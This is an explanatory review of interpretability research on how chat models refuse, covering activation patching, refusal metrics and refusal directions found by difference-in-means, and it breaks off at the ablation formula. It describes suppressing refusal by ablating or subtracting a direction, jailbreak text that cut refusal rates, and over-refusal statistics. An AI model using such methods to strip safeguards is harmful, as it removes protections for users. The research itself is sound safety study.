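# How researchers study refusal inside chat models, and how they organise the work

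## Refusal in chat models and how it is measured

A chat model is a language model that its developer has fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Nearly all chat models turn down some requests, and a reply that does so is called a refusal. For example, a chat model will write a memorial speech when asked, but it will usually respond with an apology if asked for a guide to cheating in online exams by hacking the system. When a model turns down a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, researchers call this over-refusal.

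Chat models learn to refuse through training, not from a rule written by a programmer. The behaviour is spread over billions of learned numbers, so researchers have to search the model to find its cause. They want to know which components produce refusal, at which point in the text, and whether the same mechanism serves for every kind of request. A second question is who does this research, and under what arrangements. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the starting point for many later studies, lists among its authors an independent researcher, people at three universities and an employee of the AI company Anthropic. Its two lead authors began the project in a mentoring programme.

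### How a chat model comes to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. It learns to do both in a second stage, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods. In supervised instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns their preferences, and training pushes the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Refusals enter this stage as examples to imitate, or as the preferred answer to a harmful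 request.

*RSafe* (2025) describes how developers also work on safety before and after this stage, by filtering the pretraining text and placing separate classifiers around the finished product to block unsafe output. A blocked message can look like a refusal to the user even though the chat model did not refuse. Researchers who study internals mostly avoid this confusion because they run open models themselves to get access to the activations (the numbers a model computes at each layer).

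Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) count as refusals some replies to requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person with a body. The boundary between refusal and compliance is also blurred. For *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), researchers read more than 2,000 ChatGPT replies, intending to sort them by hand into two classes. They ended up with eight, which they had to merge into two to train a classifier.

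### One request, from text to first word

Before the request for the exam-hacking guide reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed frame that marks who is speaking. One marker opens the user's turn before the request, another closes it afterwards, and then a header marks the start of the assistant's turn. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has five template tokens after the request, including the word "assistant" and a final pair of line breaks.

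A tokenizer turns the whole string into a list of tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Leaving out some normalisation and the handling of word order, Arditi and colleagues write each layer as two additions, where x is the residual stream of the token at position i:

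- after attention: x′ = x + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)
- after the MLP: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step consists of many attention heads, components that copy information from some token positions to others. For the current token, each head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP step works on one token at a time, and each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. The small Gemma 2B model repeats both steps 18 times, and the largest Llama 2 model repeats them 80 times.

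After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

The immediate cause of a refusal is that, at the last template token, "I" (as in "I cannot") or "Sorry" scores higher than "Here" or "Sure". The words about hacking and exams are several positions earlier, and MLP layers cannot move information between positions, so some attention heads must carry the relevant information forward. Because every component only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can in principle measure what each one contributed.

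### Why researchers look at the template tokens

Each token in these models can draw only on the text up to that point. The marker that opens the user's turn therefore holds no information about the request, and a word in the middle of the request holds none about the words after it. The template tokens after the request can draw on all of it. Because these tokens are the same for every request, any difference in their activations must come from the text before them. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last template token. Joad and colleagues take their sparse-feature readings at this position, which they call the model's "decision state".

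That argument shows where a decision could be made. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is made there, using six chat models and pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal token length. On harmful requests, attention from the final position tended to shift from the request to the template. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one head shifted from the noun "tea" in the request to the word "assistant" in the template. The team then replaced what the heads read from one region during a harmful request with the values from a harmless request. Replacing the template values in only a few heads changed the model's leaning a great deal. Replacing the request values changed it much less, in most models even with many heads. The team measured this leaning by applying a simple linear formula to the last layer and did not judge whole replies at this step,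 so the result is indirect.

A cruder test leaves the template tokens out. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that removing them reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. The tokens clearly matter, but all three models still refused most harmful requests without them. Some of the drop may come from giving the models a format unlike those in their training. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the last token of the request mainly encodes whether the request is harmful, while the last template token mainly encodes whether the model will refuse.

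*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant header again partway through a reply and found that a linear boundary could separate harmful from harmless cases far better at the header tokens than at the words of the reply. This held in models from Llama and Gemma to DeepSeek and gpt-oss. The result shows that information about harmfulness is present at the header, but only an intervention can establish whether the model uses it.

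### Sufficient and necessary components

Researchers call a set of model components, and the connections between them, a circuit if together they produce a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) treats the model as a graph and keeps the connections that change the output when the experimenter overwrites them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest circuit that produces the behaviour.

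Researchers can use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, to test whether an attention head's output is sufficient or necessary for refusal. Neither property implies the other, so each needs its own experiment. The output is sufficient if copying it from a refused request into a harmless run makes the model refuse. It is necessary if overwriting it in a refused run with its value from a harmless run makes the refusal disappear.

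If refusal needs signals from two heads at once, inserting one signal into a harmless run does nothing because the other is still missing, so both heads look irrelevant. Overwriting either signal in a refused run stops the refusal, which shows that both heads matter. If either head is enough on its own, inserting one signal triggers refusal, but overwriting one changes nothing because the other still triggers refusal. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that a greedy automated search that relies only on restoring signals will report only one of two components that are needed together.

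When an experimenter disables an attention head, a backup head sometimes takes over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, making the original head look far less important than it was. Sufficiency can also be trivial. The residual stream at the last position after the last layer determines the first word by itself, so copying it from a refused request will always start a refusal, without showing where the model computed the decision to refuse. For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires four results before calling something a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation (removal of the component's contribution) destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

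### Scoring the first word

All of these experiments need a numerical measure of refusal. The one that takes the least compute uses the model's scores for the first word of its reply, so the model doesn't have to generate a reply. The experimenter takes the score of a refusing word such as "Sorry" and subtracts the score of a complying word such as "Sure". Because softmax converts these scores to probabilities, the difference is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the refusing word is. Zero means the two words are equally likely, and 2.3 means the refusing word is about ten times as likely. The difference varies continuously, so it captures small effects that would leave the final text unchanged.

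Models open refusals differently, so a fixed pair of words will miss refusals from a model that always begins them with "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues therefore chose one or two refusal tokens for each model family, added up their probabilities to get P, and used log(P / (1 − P)). The measure suits models whose safety training shows mainly in the opening words. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) takes this pattern from earlier work and builds on it.

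The measure ignores everything after the first word. For Llama 3 the single refusal token is the "I" of "I cannot", but many helpful replies also start with "I". One of the paper's examples, from a Llama 3 model whose refusal signal the experimenters had suppressed, begins "I'm happy to help!" In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the first word may not show whether the model is refusing. The measure can also affect which requests are included in the data. Arditi and colleagues used it to drop harmful requests that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse, which makes the experiment cleaner but leaves fewer of the awkward cases.

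### Matching stock phrases

Researchers can also let the model write its reply and then search the text for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues used twelve phrases and counted a match anywhere in the reply as a refusal. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counted matches only at the start of the reply, but its list included "no," and "no.", which can just as well begin a direct answer to a yes-or-no question.

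This method does worst on gibberish, which contains no refusal phrase and so passes as compliance. That hardly matters in ordinary use, but it matters a lot in causal experiments, where an intervention that breaks the model will look like one that removed only refusal. The first-word score has a similar flaw, since a broken model also gives refusing words a low probability.

Coherent replies can also be hard to classify. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared phrase matching and a trained classifier against human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), by another group, did the same on replies to 50 harmful instructions.

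| Check against human labels | Phrase matching | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 68% | 86% |

Phrase lists seem to miss refusals more often than they raise false alarms. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* the phrase list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones, and in *Beyond a Single Direction* it caught only 36% of refusals while classifying every compliant reply correctly. A hand check in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) confirmed 63 of 67 flagged replies as refusals; in the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer. That check covered only flagged replies, so it doesn't measure how many refusals the filter missed. Treating different apostrophe characters as the same added one more flagged reply, which was a false alarm.

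This matters for the template experiment above, because Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. If a model without its template refused in different words, they would have counted the refusal as an acceptance, so part of the reported drop in refusals could be a change in wording.

### Judging the whole reply

A classifier or a second language model can also label the reply, though what it labels varies. Arditi and colleagues paired their phrase count with Llama Guard 2, a model that labels text safe or unsafe, and the two disagreed on some replies. One reply opened with a stock refusal and then supplied the harmful outline, so it counted as both refused and unsafe. Another gave a tutorial for a bomb made of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. That reply was harmless but not a refusal, and a safety label alone would not have distinguished it from a genuine refusal.

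Judges that look for refusal itself need rules for such cases. Under the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the requested content is compliance, an on-topic answer without the usable specifics is a refusal, and a request for clarification is neither. The rubric in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as compliance if it answers a question by correcting the question's false premise. These rules are sensible, but other researchers could reasonably choose different ones, and refusal rates measured under different rules would not be comparable. Human annotators also disagree about some replies. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the two annotators gave the same label to 90.5% of replies before they discussed the rest.

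A judge model can also refuse to give a verdict, which *Think Before Refusal* (2025) cites as a reason for combining phrase matching with human review. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the safety filter on one judge, Google's Gemini, sometimes returned an empty string. The experimenters retried with shorter excerpts of the reply and, if the result was still empty, recorded the verdict as missing.

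## Activation patching and the search for refusal heads

Thousands of a chat model's activations differ between a request for bomb-making instructions and a request for a pie recipe. Many of those differences reflect the change of topic rather than refusal. Activation patching finds the ones that matter for refusal by copying activations from one run into the other and checking whether the output changes. Researchers developed the technique on simpler behaviours such as recalling facts, and some papers call it causal tracing or interchange intervention.

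### How a patch works

An experimenter begins with two prompts that differ in the property being studied and as little else as possible. The choice of prompts matters because a patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between them. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that process the language.

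Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model. For refusal they are:

1. Run the harmful request and store the activations.
2. Run the harmless request and record how strongly the model leans towards refusing.
3. Run the harmless request again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one head at one token, with its stored value from the harmful run. Every later layer then computes from the altered value.

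The experimenter records the new leaning and repeats the third run for each head, layer or token position of interest. To compare patches across prompts, Zhang and Nanda divide the change by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs. If S is the logit of a refusing word minus the logit of a complying word, then:

effect = (S patched − S harmless) / (S harmful − S harmless)

In an invented example, the harmless run scores −4, the harmful run +6 and the patched run +1. The patch has moved the score by 5 of the 10 points between the harmless and harmful runs, so the effect is 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means it raised the score to that of the harmful run.

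A patch's effect on the score is not proportional to its effect on the replies. Closing half the gap brings the score to +1, where the refusing word is about 2.7 times as likely as the complying one, so the patched model would often start to refuse. A patch with an effect of 0.3 would leave the score at −1, and most replies would look the same as before even though the component clearly contributes.

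### Two directions

The runs above test whether an activation is sufficient for refusal, and patching harmless activations into a harmful run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising. The names come from experiments in which the "clean" prompt shows the behaviour, so for refusal the clean prompt is, confusingly, the harmful one.

Papers also differ in which end of the scale they label 1. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) replaces the residual stream of a harmful run with that of a harmless one, and a score of 1 means the harmless behaviour has fully taken over. In the example above, 1 means a full refusal.

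Noising and denoising can give different lists of components even when nothing is redundant. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Overwriting the head, the neuron or either word with values from a run on random words breaks the completion, so noising finds all of them. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its stored output already reflects both words and the head's correct output. Restoring the head alone doesn't help if "Peace" is still missing. A successful patch into a harmless run may therefore locate one stage of the mechanism and miss everything before it.

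It is safest to patch in both directions. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) swapped the outputs of heads that it links to detecting harm, and this had a clear effect in both directions in five of six models.

### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the altered activation. Path patching restricts the change to one connection. This helps resolve a common ambiguity about whether head A affects the output only through head B, or affects it directly while B boosts or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

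*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the small language model GPT-2 picks the right name to finish a sentence, introduced the procedure. The experimenter chooses a sender and a receiver, then runs the original prompt with the sender's output taken from a second prompt. This run keeps all other attention heads at their original values so that the change can't travel through them. The experimenter saves the receiver's resulting value and runs the original prompt again with only the receiver set to that value. Any shift in the output must be due to changes that reached the receiver from the sender without passing through another head.

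Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to claims about any number of paths. A researcher lists the paths that supposedly carry a behaviour, feeds a different input into all the others, and measures how much the output changes. If the list is right, the change should be small. The team used a two-layer model to test a standard account of induction, the tendency to repeat a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The initial list of paths explained 28.2% of the effect of the two heads in question, and a first round of corrections raised this to 48.6%. Since an account of a simple behaviour in a small model can miss half the effect, it is unsurprising for an account of refusal to be partial.

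### Estimating patches with gradients

Each patch needs its own run of the model, and the number of possible patches grows quickly. Even GPT-2 small has about 10,000 connections between heads, MLPs and the residual stream, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Attribution patching avoids most of these runs. If M is the measured score, a the original activation and δ the change that a patch would make to it, then:

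M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

The gradient ∇M measures how much the score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Researchers run the model once on each prompt and do one backward pass, which gives them the gradients and the activation changes for all components at once. The method is called edge attribution patching when it scores connections between components instead of the components themselves.

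The attribution patching estimate assumes that the score responds to a large change as it does to a tiny one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the layers after the patched component, which respond nonlinearly in ways the component's own curvature does not predict. The paper proposes a warning score, the size of the leading error term divided by the size of the estimate. When it is near 1, the true effect may differ greatly from the estimate or have the opposite sign. Computing the error term takes one extra backward pass. A version that applies the correction in five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with the faster, uncorrected estimate and correcting only the estimates that look unreliable.

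### Six heads in Llama 2

In December 2023 Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso, who later led the single-direction paper, used activation patching to look for the source of refusal in Llama 2 7B. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all of the form "Tell me how to make a …". The harmful objects included a bomb, a gun and a virus, and the harmless ones included a pie, a sandwich and a teddy bear. Because some objects take more tokens than others, they padded the prompts so that the last token of each object lined up. They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

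The researchers first patched the residual stream from harmful runs into harmless ones at every layer and position. Two strong effects were predictable. Patching the object's position in the early layers in effect changes the pie in the request to a bomb, and patching the last position in the late layers replaces the output itself. A third effect, in layers 5 to 15, surprised them. It appeared at the opening bracket of the marker that closes the user's turn, a template token with no meaning of its own. When they patched that position at layer 9 and let the model write, the model refused but still treated the request as one about a pie.

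Arditi and Obeso then looked for the components that produced this signal. Most of the effect at that position came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads stood out. Patching only those six at that token made the model decline harmless requests, though not always clearly, and doubling their contribution made the refusals explicit. In one reply, the model declined to explain how to make a pie, saying that food can promote unhealthy eating. They then turned the patch off and objected that pies are harmless. The model apologised, declined to help with a pie high in calories, and offered tips for a healthier one. The model could read its earlier refusal in the conversation, so the second reply doesn't show that the internal signal lasted.

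A reader asked whether the reverse worked, and it did not. Overwriting the six heads' values in harmful runs with those from harmless runs left the model refusing strongly, and so did ablating the heads. Arditi and Obeso concluded that the heads are sufficient but not necessary to induce refusal, and that other pathways must also trigger it.

That reading is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't identify the other pathways. Other heads may carry the same signal, including heads that missed the threshold for the list. Other token positions may carry it too, since the patch covered only one template token and later ones can also draw on the request. When Leong and colleagues replaced what heads read from the whole template region, the leaning of runs on harmful requests did shift a great deal. Backup heads may also have compensated for the patch.

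Tests that remove one head at a time are poor at finding such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the damage from removing each one. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads in the model. The ranking separated these from the other heads with a score of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much more each one mattered after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

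Arditi and Obeso averaged the difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted that average from the residual stream at the same token and layers. This did suppress refusal. The result also fits the idea of several routes, because the residual stream is a running total, and subtracting from it can cancel a signal whichever component wrote it.

The researchers called their study preliminary. It covered one model and only refusals involving dangerous objects. Brief tests with other prompt templates gave similar results, and four heads appeared in the results for every template. The researchers expected edge attribution patching to give a more detailed picture. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) has since applied a refined version of that method to models steered towards or away from refusal.

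### Competing instructions

Another December 2023 study, *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), looked at a related conflict in the same model, Llama 2 7B. The researchers told the model to answer truthfully with a single word but never to say a forbidden word, then gave it a sentence to finish, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The two instructions are compatible if the forbidden word is "Florida" but conflict if it is "California", in which case the model usually gives a wrong answer. Forbidding the correct answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding an incorrect one.

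The model holds back something it would otherwise say, but this is not refusal, because it still answers. The team could measure the effect on one word. They wrote the final residual stream as a sum of 1,057 terms: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. To rank the components, they replaced each one's term in a run without conflict with its term from a matching run with conflict, left the other 1,056 unchanged, and measured the change in the log-odds of the correct answer.

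Replacing the top 35 terms together (28 attention heads and 7 MLP layers) suppressed the answer as strongly as replacing all the terms. The 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 needed 36 and 34 terms, even though they have many more components.

The 35 chosen components reach the full effect partly because some of the components left out push towards the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such negative components as an unsolved problem for judging whether a circuit is complete. The test also runs in only one direction, so it shows that the 35 are sufficient but not that each is necessary.

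Counting only what a component adds directly to the output misses heads that work by changing other heads, but it avoids mistaking heads that detect a problem for heads that respond to it. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that a model may detect a conflict in one place and resolve it in another. An ordinary patch that removes the detected conflict leaves nothing to resolve, so the detecting heads appear to have resolved it. The same can happen in refusal experiments, where a head that detects danger and a head that produces the apology may both score highly.

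Finding the 35 components did not yield a simple explanation. The top-ranked head directed an average of 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, while the twelfth-ranked head directed 0.04%. A head outside the set attended to the forbidden word more than the twelfth-ranked head did, and also suppressed it more. The team could not fully explain the attention pattern of even one suppressing head.

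They did find that some heads followed crude rules. One tended to attend to "California" whether or not the word was forbidden. Here, at least, the list of components led to a prediction about behaviour that the team could check. When they forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and described the model as an assistant "from California", the probability of the correct answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%. Patching the top suppressing head with its value from a normal run raised it to 37.3%, and patching the top three heads and the top four MLPs raised it to 94.3%.

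### Single heads and over-refusal

Maskey, Dras and Naseem found much weaker effects in a more recent search, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026). They studied Llama 3.1 8B on harmless tasks that contain alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" They took the output of one attention head from a prompt that the model answered, put it into a prompt that the model refused, at the last token only, and checked whether the refusal disappeared.

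The three strongest heads, in layers 29 and 30, each flipped 3 of 49 over-refusals, or 6.1%. The next two flipped 2 each. None of the 15 heads flipped any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal depends on many late components, which vary with the task. They also state that the experiments do not identify the circuits responsible.

The contrast between 3 of 49 and 0 of 10 is weak evidence that the rates differ. If a head flipped harmful-request refusals at the same 6.1% rate, ten trials would still produce no flips more than half the time. Counting only flips also hides partial effects, because a head that closed a third of the gap in every case might never flip a reply.

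The late heads also don't contradict the earlier ones in Llama 2. Arditi and Obeso looked for components that could start a refusal, by patching six heads together into harmless runs. Maskey and colleagues used a different model and token, and patched one head at a time into refused runs to look for components that could stop a refusal. Arditi and Obeso also failed when they tried to stop refusals with the heads they had found. The residual stream sums the output of many components, and changing it at layer 30 reduced over-refusal from 55% to about 18%, so the signal at that depth seems more likely to be spread over many heads than absent.

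Maskey and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how the model represents tasks. Refusal rates for the same text depended on what the prompt asked the model to do with it. Over-refusal was 36.7% for translation and 24.0% for picking out keywords, but 1.6% for labelling parts of speech. Inside the model, activations clustered by task, most clearly at layer 12. A refused translation request lay near answered translation requests, not near refused requests for other tasks. On a scale from −1 to 1, the separation between tasks scored 0.45, while the separation between refused and answered requests within a task reached only 0.17.

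On this account, refusals of harmful requests shift the activations in much the same way across tasks, while over-refusals shift them by a small amount that depends on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, one shared direction captured 79.7% of the shifts for harmful requests and 46.9% of those for over-refusals. A patch for over-refusals would then have to correct a different small shift for each task.

The pattern was much weaker in the other two models the team tested. The gap between the two percentages was 32.8 points in Llama, but 4.3 in Qwen2.5 7B and 6.2 in Gemma 3 4B. Clustering by task appeared in all three. The claim that over-refusal lacks a shared direction therefore depends mainly on the Llama results. The harmful and harmless prompts in that comparison also came partly from different datasets.

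### What a patch can miss

All patching results depend on the choice of prompt pairs. A circuit found with "Tell me how to make a …" may not explain refusals of requests for hate speech or medical advice, and patching between such prompts does not detect components that respond equally to every request of this form. Heimersheim and Nanda advise keeping the differences between prompts narrow when searching for components, and using a wide range of prompts when checking a proposed circuit.

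The results also depend on how the experimenter alters the prompt. Some early studies added random noise to the key words instead of swapping them for similar words. When Zhang and Nanda repeated one of these studies, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. On the name-completion task, the two methods picked out different heads, and when measured by logit difference, each found only one of the three heads that move the correct name into the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words because noise may push the model into states that it never enters in normal use.

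The choice of measure can also make a patch that only damages the model look partly successful. In the invented example, the harmless run scored −4 and the harmful run +6. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that "Sorry" and "Sure" become equally likely. The score rises to 0, which the formula counts as closing 40% of the gap, although the patch gave the model no information about harm. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking each word's score separately.

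Probabilities distort the result in a different way. If the model could produce only the two words, the patch that scored +1 would raise the probability of refusing from 1.8% to 73%, and the harmful run would reach 99.8%. Measured by probability, the patch would recover 73% of the gap instead of half. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but recommend computing several measures, because agreement among them is stronger evidence than any single measure.

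An unchanged output is also hard to interpret, because the patched head may have an effect only in combination with another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere, but this does not necessarily follow.

Controls help researchers interpret positive results. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patched the same number of randomly chosen heads at the same positions, and also patched the chosen heads with activations from a prompt that followed the same rule with different words. For refusal, patching random heads would show whether any six heads could disturb the model enough to produce an apology. Patching the chosen heads with activations from a different harmful request would show whether they carry a general signal of harm or only information about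 bombs.

### From components to features

Wang and colleagues suggested that the mechanisms they found looked complicated partly because heads and MLP layers are the wrong units of description, much as a program is hard to follow in the wrong programming language. In an April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi, Obeso and their co-authors wrote that they had tried to find the "refusal circuit" with activation patching, path patching and attribution patching. These methods gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight into how refusal works. They then changed their unit of description to features, which are properties that the model represents in its activations, and asked whether many kinds of harmful request lead to one shared feature that triggers refusal.

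They offered a tentative explanation in a footnote. Recent research suggested that fine-tuning doesn't change a model's weights much, and refines existing circuits or nudges activations towards certain regions instead of building new circuits. Since models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, they wrote, it perhaps made sense in retrospect that their search for a circuit had made little progress.

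## Finding a refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts

An activation in Llama 2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. If the model represents a feature as a direction in that space, moving the point along the direction should strengthen the feature, and moving it the opposite way should weaken it. To find a candidate direction, researchers run the model on two groups of prompts that differ in the feature and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. They call this difference-in-means. The groups they choose limit what the resulting vector can capture, and the first two attempts to apply the idea to refusal used different groups.

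### Steering with multiple-choice answers

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, looked for vectors behind seven behaviours, one of them refusal. (Nina Panickssery also co-wrote the single-direction paper, under the name Rimsky.) The team had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions in which one answer refuses and the other complies. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the refusing answer at the end and once with the letter of the complying answer. The vector is the average difference between the activations at that letter, over N questions:

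v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, refusing letter) − a(question, complying letter)]

Both runs use the same question, so its topic cancels out. To steer the model, the team added or subtracted the vector v at one layer for every token after the user's prompt.

Steering with the refusal vector worked on new multiple-choice questions. In Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Steering had almost no effect on written replies. GPT-4 rated how strongly Llama 2 7B's replies showed refusal on a ten-point scale, and the averages for the three conditions were 4.62, 4.62 and 4.60. Other behaviours did shift in the same test. For example, adding the vector for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, raised that behaviour's score from 2.82 to 4.70.

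The vector for choosing a refusing answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from whatever makes the model write a refusal, or the vector may have been added too weakly. Panickssery and colleagues kept the strength low because higher strengths degraded the text. The two results also come from models of different sizes. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extends the method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and adds the vector at every token position, but it takes its vectors from the same kind of multiple-choice data.

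### A harmfulness signal that outlasts refusal

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) varied the request instead of the answer. The researchers took 64 harmful instructions from a safety test set and 64 harmless ones from a collection of real user conversations. They ran Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, on all of them, paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one, and took the difference between each pair's activations. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They scored new requests by taking the dot product of each request's activation with that direction, and the scores separated held-out harmful and harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy.

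The researchers then tested requests with added text that was known to stop models refusing. Vicuna refused 99% of harmful requests without added text, 65% with one addition and 16% with another. Classifying requests by the direction was still over 90% accurate in both cases. So the model was answering many requests whose activations were classified as harmful. The researchers concluded that it must have answered them for some reason other than a failure to recognise harm.

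That conclusion is plausible, but high accuracy doesn't show that the signal kept its strength, because the gap between the two groups could shrink a good deal before the classifier's accuracy dropped. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different collections, so differences in style may have helped the classifier.

Changing the signal did change behaviour. When the researchers added the direction to the activations, refusals of the hardest set of harmful requests rose from 16% to 81%. Refusals of harmless requests in plain form also rose, from 6% to 14%. A second version changed the activation x according to which side of the boundary it was already on:

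x′ = x + sign(x · v) v

This method pushes activations that look harmful further towards harm and those that look harmless further away from it. With it, the model refused 83% of the hardest set and wrongly refused 12% of plain requests. Neither experiment removed the direction to see whether ordinary refusals depend on it.

### Choosing one vector from many

The April 2024 post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* proposes that a shared feature triggers refusal. If so, erasing that feature should stop the model refusing, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

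For the full paper two months later, Arditi and colleagues drew harmful requests from several published safety test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used 128 requests of each kind to compute vectors and another 32 of each kind to choose among those vectors. None of these requests appeared in the final tests.

At each layer l and each template position i after the request, they averaged the residual stream over the 128 harmful requests to get μ, and over the 128 harmless requests to get ν. The candidate vector is the difference:

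r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

Its direction shows how the two averages differ, and its length shows by how much. With 32 layers and five template tokens, Llama 3 8B has 160 candidates. The team chose between them by running three tests on the validation requests:

1. They removed the candidate direction while the model read harmful requests, and recorded the average first-word refusal score.
2. They added the candidate vector while the model read harmless requests, and recorded the same score.
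3. They removed the direction while the model read harmless requests, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

The chosen direction was the candidate whose removal lowered the refusal score most, among those that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the refusal tokens more likely than not, removing it had to leave predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. Directions in those layers lie close to the directions for particular output words, so removing one might only stop the model from writing the "I" of "I cannot", which would reveal little about why it refuses.

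In Llama 3 8B, the best vector came from layer 12, at the marker that closes the user's turn. Arditi and Obeso had found their unexpected patching effect at the corresponding marker in Llama 2. The two results may be related, though in several other models the best vector came from the last template token.

This procedure selects a vector by its effect on the model's behaviour, whereas *Representation Engineering* selected one by how well it described the variation between prompts. With 160 candidates and 32 validation requests of each kind, some vectors will look good partly by luck, so only the separate test requests give a fair measure. The finding that the vector induces refusal is also somewhat circular, because the team had required it to do so during selection. The April post is more informative on this point, because the researchers selected that version's direction only for its ability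 to stop refusals, and it induced them as well.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

The method uses two operations. Steering by addition moves an activation x by a chosen multiple α of the vector:

x′ = x + αr

Arditi and colleagues set α to 1, which shifts a harmless prompt's activation by the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations. They added the vector at every token, but only at the layer it came from.

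Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. It uses the unit vector r̂, which is r divided by its own length:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

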